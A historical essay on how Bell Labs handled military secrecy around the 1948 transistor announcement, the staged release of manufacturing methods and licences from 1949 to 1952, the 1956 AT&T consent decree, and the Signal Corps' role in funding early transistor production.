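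He would also have needed a legal basis, and no contract or statute clearly covered the transistor. The services could still have asked Bell Labs to hold back. Refusing would have been awkward because Western Electric had a military radar business, though Brattain was sure that the Labs would have tried to fight. If Bell Labs had asked the officers for a decision, it would have conceded that they had the authority to make it.

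The interviewer asked Brattain why Bell Labs had told the military at all, since the services could have read the news a week later. Brattain replied that the Labs had felt responsible for the country's defence since the First World War and knew that an amplifier of this kind had military uses. He also said that if the officers had first learned of it from the newspapers, "then they could have yelled".

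Both inventors had worked under military secrecy. Brattain spent 22 months of the war working on detecting submarines magnetically. The Franklin Institute's *Case Files* record that Bardeen worked on classified projects at the Naval Ordnance Laboratory for four years, and that he remarked in 1945 that the armed services controlled the country's scientific talent. According to Hoddeson, Brattain believed that most restrictions imposed in the name of national security turned out to be foolish.

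PBS reports that the officers returned to their offices and discussed whether to keep the transistor secret. Some thought it should stay secret at least until someone understood what it could do, but "in the end, nobody said a word". That may be true of classification, but Brattain recalled that the services replied almost at once on another subject.

### A rival claim from a military laboratory

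The message was that a man in one of the military's own laboratories had something similar. Bown and Shockley hurried to the Washington area that week and met the man and his superiors. Shockley quickly proved to him that what he had was nothing like the transistor. Brattain did not name the man or his laboratory, or describe what he had built.

According to Brattain, the military had wanted to join in the press announcement. After the meeting, Bell Labs announced the device alone. He mentioned no other request from the services. Since they wanted to take part in the announcement, they had presumably stopped thinking about keeping the device secret. A valid claim would still have mattered, because if a government laboratory had built the same device, the services could have classified their own version without having to persuade AT&T.

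The laboratory was probably the Navy's, though the evidence is thin. It comes from an exchange between Brace and Koblentz on a vintage-computer mailing list, *Anniversary of transistor day*. Brace had heard at a museum at Camp Evans, a former Army research site in New Jersey, that the transistor was first developed there in secret. Koblentz replied, citing *Crystal Fire*, Riordan and Hoddeson's history of the invention, that the Navy had the similar secret project. Brattain's story fits this well enough, since the Naval Research Laboratory is in Washington, while the Army's electronics laboratories were in New Jersey, like Bell Labs. But Bown and Shockley could equally have gone to Washington to see senior Army officers.

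Koblentz also credits Harold Zahl, the director of research at the Signal Corps laboratories at Fort Monmouth, which included Camp Evans. In Koblentz's summary of the book, Zahl assured Bell Labs that no Army-funded researchers already had the device, and was "key in ensuring" that the Army did not make it secret. Zahl's post would have let him give such an assurance and given his opinion weight. But Brattain did not mention him, and neither does the PBS account, which draws on *Crystal Fire*. Petersen (1991), a short tribute written for the museum on Zahl's old site, praises his radar work but doesn't mention the transistor, which is a little surprising if he was known there for saving it from classification. Zahl may well have argued for release, but a one-line summary on a mailing list can't establish that his view was decisive.

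### Permission or silence

*True Genius* portrays Bell Labs as more deferential to the military. In Hoddeson's account, the company felt obliged to get a military release because the amplifier might have military uses. While they waited, Bardeen and Brattain sent a letter about the invention to *Physical Review* and asked the editor not to print it until Bell Labs had official word that the device would not be classified. That word did not come until June, to their considerable relief.

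The dates leave room for only a short wait for the military's decision. Brattain said that the officers at the 23 June briefing were the only group outside the Labs to have the information before the press. If so, the services had nothing to decide on before that day. Riordan and Hoddeson date the submission of the Physical Review letter to 25 June. A request to hold the letter until the military had responded would therefore have covered about five days, during which Bown and Shockley went to Washington.

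Much of the conflict disappears once the dates are in order. Bell Labs had told the officers that they could object, so it made sense to delay publishing the paper until the time for objecting had passed. It is still disputed whether anyone explicitly told the company that the transistor was free of military secrecy. Hoddeson's wording implies that someone did, but she quotes no letter of clearance. Brattain described a plan that required no answer from the officers. The Washington meeting could explain both versions, since a senior officer who had just watched Shockley dispose of the rival claim might easily have added that the services had no objection.

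Brattain's memory of the briefing may be unreliable. He was speaking 26 years later, he had not run the briefing, and he misplaced at least one event of that summer. He remembered the Purdue physicist Seymour Benzer attending the press conference in the auditorium at Murray Hill, New Jersey. Hoddeson places the press conference at the company's building in Manhattan, and PBS's *The Big Announcement* (1999) places Benzer at a separate demonstration for scientists on 20 July. The PBS account of the briefing is not independent confirmation, because it opens with a quotation from Brattain's interview and relies on a book that Hoddeson co-wrote.

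Brattain may have confused two auditoriums, but he is less likely to have invented the strategy, which he explained several times under questioning without changing his account. His is the better guide to how Bell Labs approached the officers. Hoddeson's account is useful for the letter, which shows that the company took the possibility of classification seriously enough to hold back its scientific claim to the invention.

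The one-week notice is weaker evidence of a plan than the unasked question, because the patent is enough to explain the late briefing. History of Computer Communications states that Bell Labs told the military so late to prevent it from blocking the release. That may be right, but the lawyers filed the final patent application only on 17 June, and the company was unlikely to show the device to any outsider before then. Bell Labs could still have briefed the officers and postponed the press announcement for a month, but it chose not to.

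### The announcement of 30 June

At the press conference, Bown held up a small metal cylinder and explained that it contained no vacuum, filament or glass tube. Audience members listened through telephone receivers as he spoke into a handset, with and without a transistor in the circuit. Bell Labs also demonstrated a television amplifier and a tubeless radio that used eleven transistors to receive local stations.

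The New York Times gave the transistor a few sentences in its radio column on page 46. The New York Herald Tribune reported that engineers expected a revolution in electronics. Physical Review printed three short papers on 15 July, and in September Electronics published the dimensions, voltages and measured characteristics of a working unit, which were enough for a competent laboratory to attempt a copy.

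Readers abroad could learn about the transistor from the general press. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The First Introductory Report of Tansistor*, Torao Ichinomiya bought Time magazine at Tokyo Station and found an article on the transistor headed "Little Brain Cell". When he hurried to his laboratory the next morning to share the news, his manager already knew.

### Could the services have kept it secret?

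The officers who wanted more time had a reasonable case. Nobody yet knew what the device could do, and competitors learned from the announcement that a crystal amplifier was possible. Edward Herold, a researcher at RCA, had been interested in such an amplifier for years but had been looking for something more complicated. *RCA History* quotes the notebook entry he made after reading the news, in which he wrote that the Bell device was simpler than anything he had "believed workable".

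But a rival who learned or guessed the central idea could act on it quickly. The transistor was a germanium rectifier with a second wire very close to the first, and germanium rectifiers were already on sale. The magazine Electronics listed one common type at $1.20, or 53 cents for manufacturers buying in bulk. Brattain recalled that radio enthusiasts bought germanium diodes and made their own transistors before they could buy them in shops.

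The germanium had come out of a wartime radar programme at Purdue University in Indiana, under the physicist Karl Lark-Horovitz. Bardeen and Brattain had some of it at hand when they switched from silicon in December 1947. The Purdue group had seen part of the transistor effect without recognising it. In *A Case Study in Serendipity*, Bray (1997) recalls that his first task there as a graduate student was to press a metal point onto germanium and measure the resistance as current spread out beneath it. The resistance was ten to a hundred times lower than theory predicted, because the point was injecting holes that made the germanium around it conduct better. Bell's transistor used the same effect, with a second wire to collect the holes.

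Purdue put its anomalous results into a wartime report that circulated widely, and its physicists discussed them with visitors from Bell and other companies. One of them, Benzer, met Brattain of Bell in a corridor at a physics conference in New York in January 1948 and suggested that a second contact close to the first might help to explain the low resistance. Brattain, who had already done that experiment with Bardeen, said that it would probably be a very good one and walked away.

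Purdue's research alarmed Bell's inventors, and Bell's secrecy made matters worse because they could not publish to establish that they had been first. Bardeen scolded his wife for mentioning to a friend in a letter that he worked on semiconductors, because the friend knew people at Purdue. Bray later thought the danger had been smaller than they feared. His group at Purdue was studying a material and had no plan to build an amplifier. Its members had occasionally talked about building one, but Lark-Horovitz did not push the idea, and by 1947 most of the wartime team had left. After the July demonstration, Benzer told Brattain, "We had no idea of this." Purdue might have stumbled on the transistor within months if someone had tried Benzer's experiment, but it might also have kept measuring resistance for years.

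Two German physicists near Paris, Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, were much closer. Both had worked on radar in wartime Germany and now made germanium rectifiers for a French subsidiary of Westinghouse, under contract to the French telephone authority. *The Transistor, Part 2*, a history of the invention, recounts that Mataré returned to a wartime experiment with two contacts and found that the second could sometimes control the current through the first if he placed them within a tenth of a millimetre of each other. Welker's team grew purer crystals, and the amplifier worked reliably by June 1948, before they had heard of Bell's.

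Brattain thought little of Welker and Mataré's claim to have discovered the transistor independently. He and Shockley visited them in France, where a colleague said privately that the two men had no scientific claim to the discovery. Bell Labs tested some of the French devices and found them "just junk". Welker and Mataré filed their patent on 13 August 1948, six weeks after the press conference, so the filing does not prove what they had in June. However, Brattain was defending his own priority, and a poor device could still have been invented independently. Hoddeson cites the historian Kai Handel, who concludes that Welker and Mataré never understood how their amplifier worked. Handel also thinks that any laboratory with pure germanium and experience of point contacts would probably have tried placing two contacts close together.

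An American order would not have bound a French laboratory. Washington could have asked Paris to keep quiet as well, but the French had little reason to agree. When Bell's announcement reached France, a member of parliament asked why the telephone authority hadn't produced such a device, and was told that it had. If Bell Labs had been ordered to keep quiet that summer, the French might well have announced the transistor as their own. Classification would then have given the Americans a few months' lead but lost them the credit.

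A secrecy order would also have focused on the wrong device. The point-contact transistor had almost no commercial impact in its first decade, according to Riordan and Hoddeson, and only Western Electric seriously tried to make it in quantity. The junction transistor created the industry, but in June 1948 it was only a design, and nobody built one until 1950. To keep the technology from an enemy, an order would have had to cover a whole branch of physics that researchers at Purdue and in Paris were already studying. The services had a better chance of protecting manufacturing methods, which readers could not work out from a journal diagram, and they later tried to do so at restricted meetings.

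## The staged release of transistor technology, 1949 to 1952

By the autumn of 1948, anyone with access to a technical library could read how the transistor worked. But few people outside Bell Labs could make a reliable one, and the Labs released the necessary methods gradually over the next four years. From 1949 the armed services had a formal say in these releases, because they were funding transistor development under the Joint Services contract.

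| Date | What Bell Labs released | Who could get it |
|---|---|---|
| June to September 1948 | The physics of the point-contact transistor and the characteristics of a working unit | Any reader |
| September 1951 | The behaviour of point-contact and junction transistors, and circuits that used them | Invited American citizens, and foreigners with military clearance |
| April 1952 | Manufacturing methods, including how to purify germanium and grow crystals | Companies with a patent licence, some of them European |
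| 1958 | A revised edition of the manufacturing papers | Any buyer |

### What outsiders could learn before 1951

Right after the 1948 announcement, Bob Olsen, the chief engineer of Geophysical Service, wrote to Bell Labs for data and samples, according to Burgess's (2011) history of the firm. The Texas company, which later became Texas Instruments, made oil-exploration instruments and military electronics. Bell Labs replied on 29 July that the only technical information available was in the *Physical Review* of two weeks earlier, and that it had no samples to give. Two transistors arrived in October, but they were fragile.

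By 1951 larger companies such as Sylvania, Raytheon and General Electric had developed their own point-contact transistors without much help. General Electric had also invented a new kind of junction transistor, the alloy type, which it presented at a conference in Durham in June 1951. At the same conference Bell's engineers discussed their grown junction transistor, which they made by changing the impurities in molten germanium while drawing a crystal out of it.

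Long before the transistor, Bell Labs was more willing to publish science than manufacturing processes. In the interview *Jack Scaff* (Hoddeson, 1975), Scaff, who joined in 1929 and later prepared the Labs' silicon and germanium, said that management had published scientific results freely but often held back techniques that might give the company an advantage. Some of his work on purifying magnetic materials was never published. So when Bell Labs withheld a process in 1951, the military may not have been the reason.

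### The restricted symposium of September 1951

The Labs held their first transistor symposium at Murray Hill from 17 to 21 September 1951. Nearly 300 guests attended, according to *1951 Transistor Symposium* (1951), a report in the company's magazine, Bell Telephone Record. More than 100 came from the Army, Navy, Air Force and other government agencies, nearly 100 from industry, and others from about twenty universities. The Labs had asked the services to nominate their own representatives and contractors whose work would benefit from the details.

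The magazine described the material as "necessarily 'restricted'", then the lowest classification level, so everyone present was either an American citizen or someone the services had specifically cleared. An American engineer apparently needed an invitation but no personal clearance. The meeting itself was not secret, and in November the magazine printed the speakers' names, the titles of their talks, and details of the buses that had brought about 250 visitors from New York each morning.

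Mervin Kelly, by then president of the Labs, told the guests that Bell had proposed the symposium to help circuit and systems engineers, particularly those with military projects. The programme suited them, as the first few of its 24 items covered the state of the technology and the theory, and most of the rest dealt with amplifiers, oscillators, modulators and the parts of a digital computer. None of the titles refers to purifying germanium, growing crystals or assembling a transistor. A company needed that information to make transistors, but an engineer who could buy them could design a radio without it.

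In *The Great Transistor Symposium of 1951*, McMahon (1990) recalled attending for Hughes Aircraft. He found J. H. Felker's talk on computers the most exciting. It reported that assemblies of point-contact transistors had run for over a year without a failure. But the visitors had very little access to the laboratories where Bell made the devices. McMahon explained this as a commercial decision to keep Bell's processing secrets for companies that bought a patent licence.

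He also remembered that Hughes paid $25,000 to attend and to receive a book of the proceedings. He was probably wrong about the payment, because $25,000 was the price of the licence, which Hughes did not sign until April 1952. It would also have been odd to charge guests whom the services had nominated. The book was *The Transistor*, a 792-page volume that Bell Labs produced under an Army contract. It included Shockley's main paper on junction transistors, which he had published openly in 1949, so part of what the guests took home had never been secret.

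### Secrecy, suppliers and the antitrust suit

The Korean War, which began in June 1950, gave the armed services reasons both to keep transistor technology secret and to share it. Burgess says that the military favoured secrecy because of the war. But the services also wanted large numbers of transistors, and Western Electric was making very few. Kelly told the symposium that improved point-contact transistors were becoming available in small numbers and that junction transistors would be ready for limited experiments by the end of the year. A service that designed transistors into its equipment would want more than one supplier, in case the first had a strike or a fire, or couldn't keep up with demand. For that, more companies had to learn how to make transistors.

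An antitrust suit gave AT&T another reason to share the transistor. In January 1949 the Justice Department sued the company, alleging that it shut other manufacturers out of the market for telephone equipment by buying from its own subsidiary, Western Electric. The department wanted the court to separate the two companies. PBS's *Deciding to Share* (1999) reports that Kelly wanted to show, while the case was pending, that Bell shared its inventions willingly.

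AT&T also expected to benefit from other companies' improvements. Jack Morton, who led transistor development at Bell Labs, said in 1968 that if you cast your bread on the water, "sometimes it comes back angel food cake" (reprinted in PBS's *Sharing the Technology*, 1999). General Electric's alloy junction transistor was one such improvement. It suited mass production better than Bell's grown type and became the most widely made transistor of the 1950s.

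These motives are hard to separate, but the antitrust suit can't have been the original one. Scaff recalled that Ralph Bown had hurried the patent work in early 1948, a year before the Justice Department sued, because he was confident that no one could exploit the transistor fully unless the information spread widely. The suit may have made AT&T quicker or more generous. The military services mainly affected when the information was released and who was invited to receive it.

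### A licence for $25,000

Throughout 1951 the managers of Geophysical Service asked Western Electric for a licence, and Western Electric told them the transistor business was not for them. According to Burgess, the military then agreed that Bell could license any company in a NATO country. On 25 September 1951, four days after the symposium ended, the Patent Office issued Shockley's patent on the junction transistor. Bell began offering non-exclusive licences to anyone who paid $25,000 in advance.

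The NATO condition can't have been as strict as Burgess describes. EEJournal's *The Transistor at 75* reproduces a list from AT&T's archives of 35 companies that took licences in 1952, with the month each signed. Those that signed in April included Ericsson, from neutral Sweden, and Siemens & Halske and Felten & Guilleaume, from West Germany, which didn't join NATO until 1955. The services may have approved these companies individually, or the actual rule may have covered friendly countries more broadly.

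Nineteen American companies signed in February and March, but no foreign company signed before April. This may be because the military decided late on foreign licences, though European firms may just have taken longer to negotiate.

The licensees learned how to make transistors at a second symposium, from 21 to 29 April 1952. Bell Labs' own history, quoted in EEJournal, describes six days at Murray Hill followed by two at Allentown, Pennsylvania, where Western Electric had been manufacturing point-contact transistors since October 1951. More than 100 people came. Mark Shepherd of Texas Instruments later said that Bell's staff "worked the dickens out of us" and were open and helpful.

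Shepherd's colleague Boyd Cornelison saw Bell's crystal puller, which dips a small seed crystal into molten germanium and slowly draws it out so that a larger crystal grows on the end. He made two sketches of it in his hotel room that night. Their company built its own puller and in June grew its first crystal, using the last of two seeds that Bell had supplied. By August it was producing point-contact transistors. Four months is very fast for a company with no previous semiconductor experience, which suggests how useful the withheld methods had been.

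Seeing a machine was not enough to learn how to run it. John Saby, who invented the alloy junction transistor at General Electric, complained that Gordon Teal, Bell's expert on growing crystals, published papers on the subject but never disclosed many of the details needed to make it work. Texas Instruments solved this problem by hiring Teal at the end of 1952.

### How many companies came?

Historians' counts of the companies at the April symposium range from 20 to 40. The figure of 40 comes from the Labs' own history, which counts 26 American and 14 foreign licensees. The attendance list that survives in AT&T's archives has only 37 companies, 25 American and 12 foreign, plus four people with no stated employer. Those four may have come from the one American and two foreign companies missing from the list. Hughes is a plausible candidate for the missing American company, since it had signed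 a licence by the end of April.

Some of the lower figures probably come from counting something other than all the companies that attended. PBS gives 26 companies from the United States and abroad, which looks like the total for American companies alone. A well-known list of 34 attendees in Bo Lojek's history of semiconductor engineering is nearly identical to AT&T's list of 35 licensees, including Telefunken, which did not sign until December. The surviving attendance list has 37 entries, but five were subsidiaries of the telephone group ITT, so the total falls to 33 if ITT is counted once.

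General Electric and Westinghouse attended, although neither appears among the licensees of 1952. Scaff's interview suggests this was because both already had patent agreements with Bell. It is less certain that RCA and Sony attended. Computer History Museum's *1952* names both as participants, but neither is on the attendance list, and the company that became Sony got its licence later. Burgess quotes an RCA manager, Stuart Seeley, complaining that Bell had sat the group down in hard chairs and thrown theory at them until they were exhausted. But that sounds more like the symposium of September 1951, which had lectures on theory and circuits, than this one, which included two days at a factory.

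### Did the military keep zone refining secret?

One of the methods Bell Labs revealed to licensees in April 1952 was zone refining, a way of making extremely pure germanium. By a common account, the Labs had kept it secret for almost two years at the military's request. The dates support the claim about the length of the secrecy better than the claim that the military requested it.

Zone refining works because many impurities dissolve more easily in liquid germanium than in solid. If an impurity is ten times as soluble in the liquid, its concentration in the first germanium to freeze is only a tenth of that in the melt. A chemist at Bell Labs planned to use this to purify germanium by freezing an ingot from one end, pouring off the last 5 or 10 per cent of the liquid, which held much of the impurity, and repeating the process four or five times. William Pfann, who had started at Bell as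 a messenger boy, thought that sounded like a lot of work. According to Ross (1987) in *Zone Refining*, he was taking his daily lunchtime nap when he found a better way.

Pfann passed a long germanium ingot through a row of heating coils, each of which melted a narrow zone that moved along the ingot. Purer germanium froze behind the zone, while the remaining liquid carried impurities towards the far end. Each later zone repeated the separation on germanium that was already cleaner, so one pass through the coils replaced several separate meltings. With further development, the method could leave as little as one foreign atom in ten billion.

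The Computer History Museum's *1951* cites Pfann's notebook entries of 24 and 30 October 1950 and his first paper on the method, from July 1952. Licensees therefore waited about 18 months and the public about 21, which roughly matches "almost two years".

The military request for secrecy is plausible because the services were paying for transistor development, the country was at war, and Bell said nothing about manufacturing at the restricted symposium. But neither the museum nor Ross, who draws on Pfann's own recollections, mentions a request, and Bell had its own reasons to wait. Pfann's patent application dates from November 1951, so the lawyers would probably have wanted silence for the first thirteen months anyway. After that, Bell was preparing to teach its methods to companies that had each paid $25,000. If officers asked for secrecy, the request may have changed little before the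 last few months, unless it also influenced when Bell filed the patent application and held the second symposium.

After the method became public, the Army made no visible effort to restrict it. In March 1953 two researchers at the Signal Corps laboratory at Fort Monmouth published their own variant in the *Physical Review*. Silicon melts at a much higher temperature than germanium and reacts with almost any container, so the researchers melted a short section of an upright silicon rod and let surface tension hold the liquid in place. Henry Theuerer at Bell Labs and a group at Siemens developed the same technique independently.

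Part of Pfann's idea had been public for decades. Several years after his first paper, he learned that in 1928 the Russian physicist Peter Kapitza had described passing a single molten zone along a crystal. Kapitza was interested in growing crystals, and apparently neither he nor his readers saw that the zone could purify them.

### Were the manufacturing papers classified?

Bell Labs collected the papers from the April 1952 symposium in two volumes called *Transistor Technology*, which engineers nicknamed "Mother Bell's Cookbook". Linda Hall Library's *The Transistor* describes the proceedings as initially classified because of national security concerns. It doesn't give a level or a date, and neither PBS nor the Computer History Museum mentions classification in connection with these volumes. (The museum gives the cookbook nickname to the 1951 book, which seems wrong, since Bell had left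 the recipes out of that symposium.)

Any classification must have been mild, because engineers from a dozen European companies had just attended the talks. The most likely level is Restricted, since the services had applied it to the 1951 material and could have allowed foreign licensees to see Restricted papers. If so, Eisenhower's order of November 1953 abolished that level about nineteen months after the symposium. The library's statement is probably right on this reading, but confirming it would require a surviving copy with a classification stamp.

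A classification stamp on a document would not show how long anyone treated its contents as secret. Scaff kept wartime semiconductor reports in his safe at Bell for years because officials had declassified the information but never formally declassified the documents. The company's security staff were displeased when they found the reports.

In 1958 the publisher D. Van Nostrand put a revised edition on general sale. *Transistor technology* (Bridgers, Scaff and colleagues, 1958) had expanded to three volumes and nearly 1,800 pages. Anyone could now buy a description of the manufacturing methods, six years after the licensees had learned them and ten years after the press conference.

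### The settlement of 1956

The antitrust suit was still pending when Bell trained its licensees, and the Defense Department was trying to protect AT&T from it. In 1952 Robert Lovett, the Secretary of Defense, asked the Justice Department to postpone the case because of the Korean War. In July 1953 his successor, Charles Wilson, told Attorney General Herbert Brownell that separating Western Electric from the rest of the company would damage national defence. Western Electric was building the Army's Nike anti-aircraft missiles, and AT&T had also taken over managing Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, at the government's request.

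A House subcommittee later investigated the settlement and found that AT&T had supplied material for Wilson's letter. The department's support was therefore less independent than it looked, though the company's military work was real. The letter's effect is also uncertain. Brownell had met AT&T's general counsel the month before and suggested that the company look for concessions it could accept, so he may have been ready to settle anyway.

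In January 1956, AT&T and the government agreed on a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce. AT&T kept Western Electric, as the Defense Department had wanted. In return, it agreed to license its patents to all applicants and to stay out of most businesses other than regulated telephone service, with an exception for government work.

Under the decree, companies could use Bell's existing patents without paying, apart from General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which had older agreements with AT&T. Bell could charge a reasonable royalty for patents it obtained after the decree. PBS says that Bell had to license its technologies for "reasonable royalties", while economists who have studied the decree describe the licences as free, but each description is right for only some of the patents.

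### Did free patents lead to more inventions?

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, tried to measure the effect of the free licences. The decree covered 7,820 existing patents. Inventors applying for a patent normally have to cite the earlier patents they build on, so the economists used later citations of Bell's patents to measure follow-on invention. According to a summary on AcaWiki, they counted citations over the five years after the decree.

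Citations might have risen in those years for every patent in a busy field such as electronics, so the economists compared Bell's patents with similar ones that belonged to other companies and that the decree did not affect. Follow-on invention based on Bell's patents, measured by citations, rose by 17 per cent relative to the comparison group, and young and small companies accounted for most of the increase.

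Patent citations show which later patents relate to earlier ones, but they miss the many improvements that are never patented. Companies might also have cited Bell more readily once they no longer risked a demand for royalties, which would raise the count without any additional invention. The effect was concentrated among young and small companies, which makes the main interpretation more convincing, since large firms were better able to pay Bell or trade patents with it before 1956.

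Companies had already been able to buy transistor licences since the end of 1951, so the decree made the existing patents cheaper but did not make them available for the first time. It also did not affect military secrecy, because a patent licence did not entitle a company to see a classified report or to have a Bell engineer explain the furnace settings.

In the published version of their study, Watzinger and colleagues (2020) found a lasting increase in invention only outside telecommunications. A small company could now use Bell's patents for free to make a better telephone switch, but it would have had trouble finding a buyer because AT&T still owned both the country's main telephone network and the factory that supplied it.

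## How Signal Corps money shaped the early transistor

AT&T paid for the invention of the transistor, but the armed services soon helped pay for its development. In 1949 the Army, Navy and Air Force signed the Joint Services contract with Bell Labs, and by 1953 military money covered about half of the Labs' transistor research and development. The contract gave the services control over who received the results. It is harder to tell whether the money also changed which transistors companies made, because the military and the telephone system often needed the same things.

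### The Joint Services contract

The Signal Corps, the Army's branch for communications and electronics, ran the contract for all three services. It was well qualified to judge Bell's work. In the early 1950s its laboratories at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey, employed just over 4,000 civilians, about 1,300 of them professional scientists or engineers.

The Signal Corps also funded semiconductor research outside Bell. According to Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, it continued to support Purdue's germanium group, which worried Bell's inventors, after the war. In a passage from *Crystal Fire* that Mowery quotes, Shockley asked Harold Zahl of the Signal Corps, after the private demonstration of June 1948, whether Purdue already had the transistor and the work had been classified Top Secret. Zahl said no, though the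 Purdue physicists were probably only six months away.

Under the contract, Bell Labs developed transistors and circuits for military equipment and reported on the work every three months. The contract also called for the restricted symposium of September 1951. Mervin Kelly told the guests that Bell had proposed the meeting, so the services may have written it into the contract at the Labs' suggestion.

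One contract clause let the government distribute the results. *Government Support of the Semiconductor Industry* (1995), by the historian of technology Daniel Holbrook, documents how Bell sent its quarterly reports to the Signal Corps, which passed them to other military contractors. If a Bell engineer designed an amplifier that kept working as its transistors warmed up, a company building Army radios could read about it in the next report, months before any journal article and without asking Bell. Military funding therefore spread knowledge among competing companies, but only those the services had chosen as contractors.

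Mowery, drawing on the historian Thomas Misa, reports that the military distributed 3,000 copies of the 1951 symposium's proceedings at public expense, about ten for every guest. Officers can't have expected to keep the contents from American industry after distributing so many copies. Keeping the proceedings out of public libraries, where foreign embassy staff could read them, was a more realistic aim.

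Hughes Aircraft, one of the contractors with this access, had worked for six months on an "opposed-contact" transistor before suspending the programme. SMECC's *Duplicating Ma Bell's Cooking* recounts that after the September symposium Hughes was eager to take up Bell's junction transistor, signed a patent agreement and set up a team to learn the technology. The company would probably have taken up the junction transistor anyway, since Shockley had published his theory in 1949, but the symposium gave its engineers Bell's latest measurements while they were deciding what to work on.

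In return for the money, Bell gave up control over which competitors read the reports that the military had paid for. It could still use telephone revenue for work it wanted to keep to itself, but by 1953 Bell and the military were each paying about half, and it must often have been difficult to tell which of them had paid for a particular result.

### The Army as entrepreneur

Misa's 1985 chapter, *Military Needs, Commercial Realities, and the Development of the Transistor, 1948–58*, makes the best-known case for the military's importance. Misa argued that the Signal Corps behaved like an entrepreneur. It paid for factories before there was enough demand to keep them busy, set the specifications that transistors had to meet, and favoured some types over others.

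By 1953, the Signal Corps' engineering laboratory was funding about 50 per cent of Bell's transistor research and development, according to an estimate by Misa cited in Ruttan's *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006). That year the Signal Corps also underwrote a large Western Electric transistor plant at Laureldale, Pennsylvania. By the mid-1950s it had also subsidised facilities at General Electric, Raytheon, RCA and Sylvania. Ruttan quotes Misa as writing that "the military catalyzed the establishment of an industrial base".

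The 50 per cent figure covers only one company's work on one technology during the Korean War, four years into the contract, and excludes the invention itself. The federal share of research spending across the whole semiconductor industry was lower, at nearly 25 per cent in the late 1950s, according to figures Mowery takes from the economist John Tilton.

Funding for factories may have mattered more than funding for laboratories. By 1953 the Defense Department was paying for pilot production lines, small factories for working out how to make something repeatedly, at AT&T and the four other companies. A skilled technician could assemble a good transistor at a bench, but a line had to turn out thousands that behaved alike, and early manufacturers could achieve that consistency only by trial and error. A company paying for its own line risked building it for a device that nobody bought, or that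 a better one replaced within two years. The Signal Corps took over much of that risk. Its engineers also developed a way to attach components to a circuit without soldering each one by hand.

Specifications also helped equipment designers, who needed to know what limits every transistor would meet because units from the same batch could differ widely in gain and noise. If two companies made transistors to the same limits, a designer could buy from either. The services later required a "second source", another American company able to make an identical component. To get the order, a supplier had to share its designs with that competitor, along with enough of its process for the copies to match.

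Brock's *An Existential Entrepreneur* extends Misa's argument to the whole period from 1940 to 1965. Brock adds that the military also created the market for the products of the research and factories it had paid for, as a growing customer that cared little about price. For example, an Army production contract that reached its first goals in 1962 paid for seventeen machines to make transistors for the Nike-Zeus missile defence network.

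The economist Franco Malerba, whom Mowery quotes, found that British and other European contracts concentrated on research, with more of the money going to government and university laboratories, while American contracts concentrated on development inside companies. This comparison supports Misa, since European scientists understood transistors well and European companies still fell behind. But American military budgets were also far larger, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from how the Signal Corps spent its money.

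### How much the military bought

In the spring of 1952, American companies were making nearly 8,500 transistors a month, or about 100,000 a year at that rate. *Transistor Production at All-Time High Level* (Radio-Electronics, 1952) attributes 6,000 of the monthly total to Western Electric, 1,000 to Raytheon, 800 to General Electric and 400 to RCA. *The Transistor* (History of Computer Communications) reports a similar figure of about 90,000 point-contact transistors by 1952 and says they went mainly to the military.

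Regular statistics on government purchases begin a few years later. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a RAND study of the government's role in microelectronics, reproduces them from Commerce Department data. The table below covers every year to 1960 and three later years. Private purchases are total shipments minus government purchases.

| Year | Government share of US semiconductor shipments | For government equipment ($ million) | For private customers ($ million) |
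|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 38% | 15 | 25 |
| 1956 | 36% | 32 | 58 |
| 1957 | 36% | 54 | 97 |
| 1958 | 39% | 81 | 129 |
| 1959 | 45% | 180 | 216 |
| 1960 | 48% | 258 | 284 |
| 1965 | 28% | 247 | 637 |
| 1970 | 21% | 275 | 1,062 |
| 1973 | 6% | 201 | 3,257 |

These figures cover diodes and other devices as well as transistors, and the government share was higher for transistors. They also count equipment for the space agency, the Atomic Energy Commission and other civilian bodies, so they overstate purely military demand for semiconductors as a whole. Even so, private customers bought more than half of the output every year. Ruttan's statement that military, nuclear and space purchases dominated demand well into the 1970s does not fit these figures.

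TRADIC, a computer Bell Labs finished in January 1954 with Air Force money, was one of the first large military uses of the transistor. The services wanted a computer that aircraft could carry, and vacuum tubes were heavy, hot and unreliable. Bell described the machine at a conference that December, so Air Force funding did not keep it secret for long.

Minuteman, the Air Force's nuclear missile, created much more demand after the Air Force committed in 1958 to using semiconductors in it. Its guidance computer had to be small and survive the launch, and the missile had to stand ready for years without anyone replacing parts. The rise in the government's share after 1958 fits this timing, although the same agencies were buying for many other systems.

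### Telephones and hearing aids

The telephone business, like the military, had good reasons to want transistors. Since the 1930s, Kelly had wanted an electronic replacement for the mechanical relays in telephone exchanges. Slomovic notes that several historians found no evidence that military demand contributed significantly to the invention, and that the telephone system was large enough to justify the research on its own.

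The telephone system also used the early devices. Riordan and Hoddeson record that Western Electric was putting point-contact transistors into equipment for direct dialling as early as 1952. In June 1958 Bell's magazine marked the tenth anniversary of the transistor's announcement with an issue called *The Transistor*, which had separate articles on telephone transmission, switching, subscribers' equipment and military applications. A company magazine was unlikely to play down the telephone business, but the list still suggests that Bell's engineers hadn't simply become military contractors.

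Other companies also began transistor research without waiting for a contract. After the war RCA moved its research away from military work and towards its own needs. Its annual report for 1948 listed eight new applied research projects, and according to *RCA History* three of them concerned "crystal amplifiers". RCA was therefore already studying transistors when the Army later helped pay for its production line.

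Hearing aids are a cleaner comparison because their makers did not need the military. Wearers had to carry the batteries and would pay more for a smaller device that used less power. In 1952 the Sonotone company sold a $229.50 hearing aid with one transistor and two vacuum tubes. A year later the Maico company brought out a model with three transistors and no tubes. All three transistors were Raytheon CK718s, which the Computer History Museum calls the first mass-produced transistor. The CK718 was a junction transistor, the better design, and it reached mass production through a civilian product.

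Raytheon was one of the companies with a military pilot line, and what its engineers learned at the Army's expense may have helped them make hearing-aid transistors. But hearing aids were a small market. At first, transistors had no civilian product with a market large enough to bring their cost down, according to American Scientist's *How the Transistor Shaped Music*.

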